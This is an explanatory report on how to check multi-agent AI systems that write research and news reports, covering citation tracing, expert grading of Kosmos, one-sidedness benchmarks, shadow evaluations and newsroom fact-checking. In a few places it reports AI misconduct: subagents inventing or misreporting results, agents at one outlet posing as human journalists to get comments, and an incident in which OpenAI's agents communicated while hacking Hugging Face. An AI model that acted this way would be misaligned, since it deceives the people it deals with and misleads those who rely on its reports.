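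Agents that worked on one page at a time had the lowest error rates. The rate was 3.8% for AI-Q's page excerpts and 0.9% for MS-Agent's page summaries, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries of several search results. The systems use different models for different roles, which may account for some of the difference. But MS-Agent's page summaries came from GPT-5 nano, its smallest model, which suggests that summarizing a single page is an easier task.

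### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator source excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added an instruction to its prompt not to use information without citations. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
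| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gains in recall could easily be due to chance, though the paper calls them substantial. Each gain is about 5 points, with a standard error of 5 to 6 points if the runs were independent. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a smaller margin of error, but the paper doesn't report one. The similarity of the gains adds little evidence, because both repairs were compared with the same baseline, and an unlucky baseline run would make both look better. The gain in precision from using excerpts is a little more convincing, at almost two standard errors.

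With independent runs, a 5-point gain would need about 250 questions per version to be two standard errors above zero. Both repairs require few resources and neither clearly lowered quality, so trying them before that evidence is available is reasonable.

In a second trace, after the instruction was added, missing citations had fallen from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but other citation errors had risen from 22% to 47%. Citation errors as a whole therefore fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator apparently started citing more of its sentences, but often the citation didn't cover the whole claim or the claim still relied on uncited notes. The researcher's share of the final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected when the orchestrator makes fewer errors.

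The tracing method makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators on the labels for 38 of 50 sentences (76%, kappa 0.62). With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. All the sentences came from AI-Q, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on the other two systems. In a separate check, the method and the annotators chose the same supporting passages 75% of the time.

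These errors add up along a trace. If each local verdict were right 76% of the time and the errors were independent, all three verdicts in the water example would be right only 44% of the time. A judge that is too strict would also stop too early and blame agents near the end. The figures for AI-Q's orchestrator are more reliable than those for its searcher because they depend on only one verdict.

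A team can trace a small sample of errors by hand to check the automatic results. The annotators needed about ten minutes per local test, so tracing 20 of the water report's 70 unsupported claims, with two tests each, would take nearly seven hours. If 12 of the 20 errors began with the writer, its true share of errors could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the writer needs attention.

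### Failures without a faulty sentence

Suppose a research agent notes a clause that lets the company raise the price after five years, but the writing agent leaves it out of the report. Every sentence in the report could still pass when checked on its own. To find the omission, someone has to look at how the agents worked together.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into 14 types, in a list called MAST. One type, ignoring another agent's input, fits the missing clause. In 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, 44.2% of the failures came from the system's design, 32.3% from misalignment between agents and 23.5% from verification. Experts using the list agreed well (kappa 0.88), and a model that applied it reached 0.77. The percentages may not hold for research reports, because the traces come from older models working on coding,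 maths and general tasks.

A reviewer who has classified a failure with MAST still has to find where in a long trace it happened, and models are poor at this. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 agent teams in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built teams' failures but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. In *DeFA* (2026), a model that read the logs step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%, which is close enough to tell a person where to start reading.

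One difficulty is that a failure may have no single root step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites work arguing that this is often the case. It also recommends comparing every method with a guess based only on position, since the marked errors tend to occur in predictable places. The same caution applies to AI-Q, where blaming the orchestrator for every error without reading anything would agree with the tracing method 84.7% of the time. Other tests allow for several causes, such as *POIROT* (2026), which includes faults spread over several agents and gives credit only for identifying exactly the right set.

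If a report has 70 unsupported claims, each may have arisen in a different way, so it makes little sense to ask a model which agent caused the report's errors. Tracing one sentence at a time is slower, but each verdict comes with passages that a person can check.

### Whether the team's layout spreads errors

Some team layouts may let more errors through than others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four team layouts in 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, with equal computing budgets. In the independent layout, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralized layout, agents debate with one another. The centralized layout has an orchestrator, and the hybrid layout has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents message one another.

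| Layout | Reported error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the completion rates. The paper's own range for this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because it averages the results differently.

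The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many errors, since they failed only 18% more often than a single agent. The figure is puzzling even as an estimate of extra work, because the same paper records no coordination failures for independent agents. Amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66).

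The counts of specific errors are more relevant to a research team. Agents left out facts they needed in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 11.2% with debate, compared with 24.1% when they worked independently. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator with checking the agents' work before combining it. But none of their six benchmarks involves writing a long cited report, so the rates may differ for that task.

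An orchestrator can also spread errors, because everything passes through it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a false statement spreads between agents, and in its centralized layout the error reached the whole system. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) summarizes earlier tests with deliberately faulty agents, in which a hierarchy was more robust than flat discussion. Both results can hold if the outcome depends on whether the central agent checks a claim before passing it on.

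AI-Q's orchestrator seems to have filtered out many of the researcher's errors, since far fewer got through than if it had picked notes at random, but it added many of its own while rewriting. A verifier that checks only the researcher's notes would miss the added errors, so the sentences need another check after the orchestrator's last edit.

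## Judging conclusions, omissions and balance

Even if the invented team repairs all 70 of its unsupported claims, the water report still ends with this passage: "The council gave the supply company a contract of 22 years, while the treatment and metering companies got ten years each. It also dropped its demand for new meters. The council clearly favoured the supply company."

The first two sentences pass a citation check because the contracts contain those terms and the minutes record the dropped demand. The third accuses the council of favouritism, which no document states, so a strict checker will reject it. A lenient checker may pass it because the cited contracts are on the right topic. In either case, the resident still doesn't know whether the facts justify the accusation.

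### Quotations, calculations and inferences

A judge can start by sorting the report's statements by where they come from, because quotations and inferences need to be checked with different questions.

| | Stated by a source | Calculated from sources | Inferred from several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | The supply contract runs to 2041 | The supply contract lasts more than twice as long as the others | The council favoured the supply company |
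| Question for the judge | Does the passage contain this, with the same conditions? | Are the inputs right and comparable, and does a fresh calculation give the same result? | If all the premises are true, does this follow, and what else could explain them? |
| Typical fault | A dropped condition | Figures for different periods | A premise that nobody wrote down |

Some sentences contain both a fact and an inference. "The council rewarded the company with an extension to 2041" combines a date that anyone can look up with a motive that nobody recorded. A judge should separate the two and test the motive as an inference.

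### How experts graded Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division to grade Edison Scientific's research system of the same name. The system takes a dataset and a research objective, runs many data-analysis and literature-search agents for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on what they find. The researchers gave 102 statements from three reports to expert scientists, who could not see the code or papers behind them.

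The instructions depended on the type of statement. For a result from the data, the expert analyzed the same dataset independently. For a statement about the literature, the expert looked for papers that confirmed or refuted it. For an interpretation, the expert assumed that the results behind it were correct and judged only whether it was a reasonable inference from them.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
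|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102, but these are the counts that fit them. With 19 interpretations, the true rate could be from about 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretations and the rest is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

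The 57.9% also overstates the system's accuracy, because the experts assumed the premises were correct. If an interpretation relies on one data analysis, and such analyses are right 85.5% of the time, both are right about half the time (0.579 × 0.855), assuming independent errors.

In one rejected interpretation, Kosmos inferred that the mouse brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold, because polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of brain lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The expert pointed out that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes at all. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

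Rodriques and Hinks (2025) describe the result differently in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, where they say that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. But four-fifths of the graded statements were data results or statements about the literature, and those that a reader would normally call conclusions were accurate much less often.

Edison ran this evaluation on its own product and chose the three reports as representative. It has since rebuilt the system, but *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos", gives no new accuracy figures. The weakness in interpretation isn't unique to Kosmos. Experts who reviewed three AI-written manuscripts for *Closing the Empirical Loop* found competent methods but occasional faults in interpretation and theoretical distinctions.

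### Writing down the argument

To test an inference, the judge writes the conclusion in one sentence and lists everything that has to be true for it to follow, including premises that the report leaves out. For the accusation against the council, the list might look like this:

| Premise | In the report? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The supply contract lasts 22 years and the others ten | Yes | True, according to the contracts |
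| The council dropped its demand for new meters | Yes | True, according to the minutes |
| The other companies also wanted longer contracts | No | Unknown |
| The council had no ordinary reason to agree to 22 years | No | Doubtful: the company must replace 2% of the pipes a year, and long contracts help to pay for such work |
| The council would have refused another bidder the same terms | No | Unknown: nobody opened the tender file |

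Both cited premises are true, but the conclusion depends just as much on the other three, which the team never examined. On this evidence, the report could state that the supply company got a longer contract than the others and that the team doesn't know why, but it couldn't call the company "favoured", let alone "clearly" favoured.

The judge should also ask which conclusions depend on a fact the team has corrected. A 12% price cut would have given the town something substantial in return for a long contract. The signed contract gives only 1.2%, which makes the accusation slightly more plausible and the claim that the town has good terms less plausible. If an agent changes "12%" to "1.2%" but leaves both conclusions alone, the correction is incomplete.

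### Looking for evidence against the conclusion

Agents that have settled on a conclusion tend to collect more facts that fit it. One remedy is to have a person or another agent look only for evidence against it. Before searching, this checker writes down what the records would contain if the conclusion were wrong. For example, agents might conclude that a council favoured one bidder by giving it a long contract. If the council treated everyone fairly, the tender file might show that other bidders asked for equally long contracts, and councils elsewhere might have signed similar ones.

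The comparison with other councils matters because a fact that sounds suspicious may be ordinary. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) made the same kind of comparison for three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation and cancer. They measured how well each hypothesis fitted the data, then ran the same test on thousands of random genes or sets of genes.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Kosmos also proposed that the activity of two genes before radiation would predict the response of other genes. One was unremarkable, but the other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. The third proposal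 was a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients better than 98% of random scores did, but 37% of random scores had as large an effect on risk. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the first hypothesis as false, the second as well supported for CDO1, and the third as plausible but uncertain.

The first and second verdicts are too confident. With four cell lines, a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so the data could hardly confirm or refute the DNA-repair hypothesis. For CDO1, a match rate of 0.39% means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well. If Kosmos had looked through thousands of genes before choosing one, it would probably have found a gene like that by chance. The check used the same dataset as Kosmos, so it can't rule this out. A fair test would need new cell lines.

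The same comparison works for contracts. Suppose 9 of 20 supply contracts in other towns run for 22 years or more. If those councils were fair, then fair councils sign contracts that long about 45% of the time. Even if favouritism raised that to 60%, a reader who started out thinking favouritism was 50% likely should now think it only 60 / (60 + 45), or 57%, likely. The contract's length is therefore very weak evidence of favouritism, even if it looks striking next to the two ten-year contracts.

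### One-sided and overconfident answers

A report on a disputed question can cite good sources for one side and ignore the other. *DeepTRACE*, by researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft, measures such one-sidedness statement by statement. Of its 303 questions, 168 are debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. These are worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

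A model judge, usually GPT-5, splits each answer into statements. For debate questions, it labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view the question implies. An answer is one-sided unless it has at least one statement for that view and one against. The judge also rates how confident the answer sounds on a scale of 1 to 5, and a one-sided answer rated 5 counts as overconfident.

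To check the sources, the method builds two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy (also called citation precision), the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and "citation thoroughness", the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and ten supporting pairs, so accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

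| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 51.6% | 19.4% | 68.3% |
| Bing search | 48.7% | 29.5% | 65.8% |
| Perplexity search | 83.4% | 81.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90.4% | 70.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% |
| You.com ARI | 0.0% | Not given | 39.3% |
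| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% |

Perplexity's deep-research product sounded far less certain than its search product, but it was still one-sided on 63% of debate questions. Copilot had no overconfident answers, although almost all of its answers were one-sided. Hedging a one-sided answer lowers the overconfidence figure without telling the reader what the other side argues. You.com's ARI gave both sides every time, but most of its citations failed.

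These results date from 27 August 2025, and the paper has none for later models, so they are a poor guide to the current products. They are also inconsistent in places. The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but three systems in the table fall below that range, two of them by less than a point. Gemini's figure is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. The paper refers to nine systems but lists eleven. For three systems, the share of statements that are relevant and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't explain this, so at least one of the two measures is probably wrong for those systems.

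The judge is another source of error. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a statement correlated with human labels at 0.62 on 100 items, and its confidence ratings correlated at 0.72.

Under this definition of one-sidedness, one sentence of objection among forty is enough for an answer to count as balanced. The definition can also penalize a good answer, because giving both sides equal room would mislead the reader when the evidence strongly favours one.

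Reversing the question is a more informative test. When the researchers gave GPT-5's deep research both versions of the same debate, it took the side each version implied. For the water report, one run could ask why the council favoured the supply company, and another could ask how the council made sure it treated all contractors fairly. If each report agrees with its own question, the wording determined the conclusion.

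### Finding what the report leaves out

To find what a report omits, a reader needs an outside list of what it should cover, because checking the report's citations won't reveal missing facts. Expert reports on similar subjects are a good source for this list. RubricAtlas found that a single expert report covers only about half the questions that recur in reports of its type, so the list should draw on several.

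Say a judge reads five audits of other towns' water contracts and finds 24 questions that at least three of them answer. The invented report answers 15. The traces can then show what happened to the other nine:

| What the traces show | Questions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody searched for an answer | 4 | Do the research |
| An agent searched and found nothing | 3 | Tell the reader that the answer wasn't available |
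| The answer was in the notes, but the writer left it out | 2 | Decide whether it belongs in the report |

To find out which omissions matter, the judge can add each missing fact to the report in turn and ask whether the conclusion would change. The name of the company's accountant wouldn't change it, but the clause that lets the company raise the price after five years would, because a resident who thinks the terms are good may change their mind after reading it.

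Expert reports can have gaps too, and five audits of other towns won't cover anything specific to this one. The judge should therefore also ask which document would settle the matter if it existed. The tender file would settle the accusation of favouritism.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Someone who has spent months on the same question may be the best judge of what an answer omits. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used such judges in the "shadow evaluations" they describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and an author of the original paper graded the result like a conference submission.

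One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use, separate computing power for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. But they found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported something, all of which the main agent caught.

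Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The traits tested looked hand-picked to him, and the prose was so hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, called its main inference "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. That conclusion would not follow even if every experiment were accurate.

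The logs help explain how the agents reached these conclusions. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and never started again. When automatic reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Such changes make each sentence easier to defend, but they don't answer the research question. Both papers also had fewer references than the originals (16 against 52, and 36 against 69).

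Kirgis and colleagues group the causes into five failures: poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drifting from instructions. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had much the same problems, although it found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial shifts. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while each Opus 4.8 run had used less than half.

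Two papers can't support a general success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harder on a different approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative conclusion. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

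Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Noise is a less likely explanation here because the scores were so low and the graders gave specific reasons. The study is good evidence that work with sound engineering and honest reporting can still have a bad conclusion. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, especially with newer models.

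Someone who commissions reports on contracts could run a shadow evaluation too. The agents would get the brief for a town whose auditors have finished but not yet published their report, and those auditors would grade the agents' version.

### Giving the brief to a second team

If no expert has already done the work, a second agent team can take on the same brief. It should see only the brief, because a team that has read the first report will probably adopt its framing. It should also use a different base model and, if possible, a different search service. Repeating the run on the same system is less independent but still useful. Edison's developers often run Kosmos several times on one objective to see which directions it takes. Mitchener and colleagues say these runs may not reach the same discoveries.

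The judge then lists the points where the two reports differ and looks for the cause of each. For the invented water report, the list might be:

| Difference | Cause | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The first report finds favouritism and the second finds no sign of it | Only the second team opened the tender file, in which all three bidders asked for at least 20 years | The tender file |
| Only the first report mentions the dropped demand for meters | The second team missed the minutes | The minutes |
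| The first report calls the terms good and the second calls them average | The first compares the price with the old contract, the second with neighbouring towns | What the resident wants to know |

Only the first two differences are about facts. The third comes from the wording of the brief, and more research wouldn't resolve it.

Agreement between two teams is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose favouritism is as likely as not and each team gets the answer right 80% of the time. If both find favouritism and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If both rely on the same newspaper article and always make the same errors, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If they share their errors in half of all cases, it is 86%. Two agent teams often have similar training data and find the same pages near the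 top of a search, so it is usually wrong to assume that their errors are independent.

In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, researchers gave Kosmos and Claude Opus 4.8 the same dataset and asked each to find what predicts that patients with certain immune diseases won't respond to treatment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Kosmos scored 0.51 when it tested its predictions across studies, and Claude scored about 0.45. The researchers got better results with their own models and suspect that both systems had tried too few types of model. Someone who saw only the two systems' scores might have concluded that the data contain nothing useful.

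Shared blind spots can also make estimates of what both teams missed too low. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same formula works for facts. If one team finds 30 relevant facts, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four facts are missing. But if both teams search in the same places, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low, so four is better read as a minimum.

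In the invented case, the tender file shows that the contract's length is not evidence of favouritism, but the minutes leave one fact unexplained. The report's last sentence could then read, "The council dropped its demand for new meters, and its records do not show whether it offered the other bidders the same concession."

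## Checking an investigative report before publication

The revised water report leaves open whether the other bidders got the same concession on meters, because the council's records don't show it. If nobody wrote this down, no agent will find it by searching. Someone has to ask the people involved, which distinguishes an investigation from a research report.

Suppose the resident takes the invented report to a local newspaper, which decides to pursue the story. A former council employee then sends the newspaper a page from an internal memo that reads, "The chair wants the meter demand gone before the company signs." The agents add this to their draft: "The chair of the water committee dropped the demand for new meters to help the supply company."

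This sentence might pass a citation check, but the newspaper can't print it yet. The sentence accuses someone everyone in town can identify. The memo is obviously incomplete and may be forged. The employee may have misunderstood what happened or have a grudge. The chair hasn't had a chance to respond and could sue.

The difference between a supported claim and a true one matters a lot in court. In England, a publisher relying on the defence of truth has to prove that the accusation is substantially true, and it generally can't do so by showing that another newspaper printed it first. Councils can't sue for defamation there, but a councillor can if readers can identify them. A separate defence covers publication in the public interest, and an evidence record with reliable dates can help show what the publisher did to check the story. Rules differ in other countries. In the United States, for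 example, a public official has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

### The line-by-line check

In a traditional magazine fact-check, a checker who didn't write the article marks everything in the draft that could be wrong, down to the spelling of names. The checker then checks each item against an original document or with someone who has direct knowledge. Agents can do much of the searching and comparing, but several steps still need a person.

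| Step | What agents can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every statement of fact | List the statements and link them to the evidence record | Notice what the text implies without stating it |
| Check the documents | Find passages, recompute sums and compare versions | Decide whether a document is genuine and complete |
| Check the quotations | Compare them with recordings and transcripts | Ask the sources how they know, and whether the context is fair |
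| Put the accusations to the accused | List the accusations and track the deadline | Send the questions, talk to the person and weigh the answer |
| Review the legal risk | Flag sentences that accuse someone | Take a lawyer's advice and decide on the wording |
| Check the final version | List every change since the last check | Approve publication |

The sentence about the chair claims that the council dropped the demand, that the chair was responsible, and that the purpose was to help the company. The minutes confirm the first claim. In this example they also record a committee vote of seven to two, so the chair did not drop the demand alone. An agent can find both facts in seconds. The third claim is about a motive, and the only evidence for it is the memo.

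An agent can compare the memo's date, layout and reference number with those of memos the council has published, and can read the metadata if the employee sent the original file. These checks may expose a clumsy forgery, but a careful forger would copy a real memo, so a memo that passes could still be fake. A reporter has to ask the person who supposedly wrote it whether it is genuine.

The page is numbered 2 of 3, so the reporter also asks the employee for the other pages. In the example, page 3 begins, "In return, the company will replace the lead pipes at its own expense." The memo is genuine, but page 3 makes the concession look like part of a trade rather than a favour.

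The reporter should also find out how the employee got the memo, whether they attended the meetings, and why they left the council. A grudge wouldn't make the memo false, though it might explain why the reporter received only one page. If the employee wants to remain anonymous, the agents shouldn't receive their name, because traces keep everything an agent reads and prompts may go to an outside company's servers. The evidence record can call the employee "source A", and the reporter can keep the name elsewhere.

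### The right of reply

In a newsroom, the right of reply means that people accused in an article get a chance to answer before publication. (Some countries also give people a legal right to publish an answer afterwards.) The newspaper should tell the chair exactly what it plans to print, explain the evidence as far as it can without exposing the source, and allow reasonable time to answer. A request for comment on "the water contracts" wouldn't be enough, because the chair couldn't tell from it that the article accuses anyone.

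A reply is also evidence, so the checker should test it like any other claim. Suppose the chair replies that all three bidders received the same offer, which let them skip the new meters if they replaced the lead pipes. The reporter asks for the offer letters and calls the two losing bidders. One sends a copy of its letter, and the other doesn't respond. That is fairly good evidence for the chair's version, though it doesn't show that the third letter existed. The newspaper has to drop the accusation of favouritism, but it can still report the trade of meters for pipes and let readers judge whether it was a good one.

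If the chair hadn't answered, the accusation would have been no stronger. People ignore reporters for many reasons, and lawyers often advise them to.

An agent could draft the questions, but a named person should send them, because the accused needs to know who is responsible for the article and be able to talk to that person. newmoney's *ΑΙ δημοσιογράφοι*, a Greek article on AI reporters, says an investigation by Model Republic found that an outlet called The Wire by Acutus used agents that posed as human journalists to get comments from experts. People who learn that the reporter was an agent posing as a human have good reason to distrust the article and refuse the next request for comment.

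### How BBC Eye used agents to find leads

BBC Eye, which makes investigative documentaries, gave agents a narrower job. Its team was investigating nationalist vigilante groups in Russia and had far more social media posts than it could read, so it built Haystack, a system of several agents. The team describes Haystack in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*.

One agent collects posts from a list of groups chosen by the journalists. Another assesses each post's text and images for themes such as nationalist ideology, references to migrants, raids and violence. A third turns a reporter's question, such as how many posts mention raids on migrant workers, into a database query and summarizes the result. A supervisor agent directs the work and asks the reporter to clarify unclear instructions. The system collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made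 55,000 assessments.

The team considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse posts from a single complex prompt. It decided instead to have the reporter give instructions at every stage, including which posts to assess and how many. According to the team, this made the models less likely to guess or to take the research in unintended directions.

Simplifying the answer options also produced more precise leads. Journalists first asked the model whether a post contained raids and offered four grades from "definitely" to "definitely not", then reduced the options to "yes", "no" and "not sure". ResearchRubrics similarly found that model judges agree better with experts when they don't give half marks, although the BBC team gives no figures for its own result. The four grades may have worked less well because nobody had defined the difference between "probably" and "definitely", so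 the model had to make the distinction afresh for each post.

People reviewed the agents' assessments and reasoning, adjusted the prompts, and later verified hundreds of leads by reading the evidence themselves. When the system found euphemisms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist", Russian experts on the team checked the meaning. The investigation also drew on reporting in Russia and more than a dozen interviews, including some with current and former members of the largest group, Russkaya Obshina, and with people the groups had targeted.

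The account gives no accuracy rate for the assessments or the leads. That matters less for leads than it would for statistics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of the 10,000 posts really describe raids. The agent finds 90% of them, which is 450, but wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475. A reporter who opens all 925 flagged posts will discard about half and still have 450 good leads. But an article that reported "925 posts about raids" would nearly double the true number. Reporting 925 raids would be even worse, since several posts can describe the same raid.

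Verifying the leads also doesn't show which posts the system missed, and missed posts can distort comparisons. If one group writes openly about raids and another uses euphemisms that the agent doesn't recognize, the first will look more active even if both carried out the same number. The BBC team cautiously wrote that Russkaya Obshina "appeared to have" the most prolific presence on the ground. The reporting and interviews give readers more reason to trust that finding than the posts alone would.

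The published accounts also show how easily a denial gets lost. The Reuters Institute's version cites financial documents suggesting that foundations run by people close to the Kremlin had funded the group Russkaya Obshina. *Building a Multi-Agent AI System*, the version republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), adds that the group rejected this finding. A team that condenses an investigation should link each accusation to its reply in the evidence record, so that code can flag any version that includes one without the other.

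### Newsrooms where agents write the news

BBC Eye's journalists made the editorial decisions themselves. Some newer outlets leave much more to agents. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a Reuters Institute article, cites a database with about 30 such outlets worldwide and describes five. The table also includes a plan by Mediahuis, a Belgian company that publishes about 25 newspapers and news sites. Details of the three smallest outlets come from summaries of Kahn's article by 72news.ru, a Russian news site, and by Arab48 (*الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير*, 2026).

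| Outlet | What the agents do | What a person does before publication |
|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire (US) | Monitor sources, cross-check material and write stories | The founder approves some stories and lets others go out automatically |
| Redazione Zero (Italy) | Choose, write, check and publish stories | Sets the rules but doesn't review stories |
| Moj Kraj (Croatia) | Follow over 2,000 local sources, write about 100 drafts a day and filter them | No review reported |
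| Tucson Daily Brief (US) | Produce minutes of council meetings, a podcast and videos | The owner edits high-stakes material himself |
| Journal Metro (Canada) | Draft routine news | One editor concentrates on complex local stories |
| Mediahuis (experiment) | Choose, write, edit and check stories | A person reviews each story and publishes it |

RuntimeWire became known as the first to report that OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another while hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its founder, Ryan Merket, noticed the disclosure in the transcript of a conference talk and gave the transcript to his system. His system's agents compared the disclosure with official material, earlier incident records and information about the speakers. Merket decided that it was news, and RuntimeWire published the first version about six minutes after he supplied the transcript, three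 hours before *Wired*'s story.

Six minutes was enough partly because OpenAI was publicly disclosing its own incident. The agents already had the company's account and didn't have to authenticate a leaked document or protect a source. The invented accusation against the chair has none of these advantages, and the newspaper might wait days for a reply. So the scoop is good evidence that agents can process a public statement quickly, but not that they can shorten an investigation.

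Merket puts his own name on every story, but he doesn't appear to read them all before publication. He told Kahn that his responsibilities include "deciding what can be published automatically". Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* reports that RuntimeWire has published nearly 2,000 articles since May, many "with zero human intervention". Even over five months, that would be about 13 articles a day. Merket says he works 14 to 16 hours a day, so he would have little more than an hour per article if he did nothing else. In that time he could read a short news story carefully, but he could rarely check it line by line.

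La Nación's Ryan Merket says in an interview that he would rather publish second with proof than first with a rumour. Kahn likewise reports that his system holds a story if the evidence is thin or it can't attribute a central fact. Both rules are sensible, but neither source measures how often the system follows them.

Redazione Zero has the most explicit rules of these outlets. Every morning, two agents, one based on an Anthropic model and the other on an OpenAI model, gather news independently. Other agents write the stories under a public charter, and separate verifiers can block publication. The charter normally requires two independent sources. It bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and anything that would identify a minor. Readers can object to a story and get an answer within 48 hours. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, decides whether to correct or withdraw the story, rather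 than leaving that to the agents.

Two models that find the same news agency's report still have only one source, though. The subject bans are probably a more reliable safeguard, because they keep the agents away from stories in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. They also rule out much investigative reporting. Even an excellent record at Redazione Zero would be weak evidence that its verifiers could handle the accusation against the chair.

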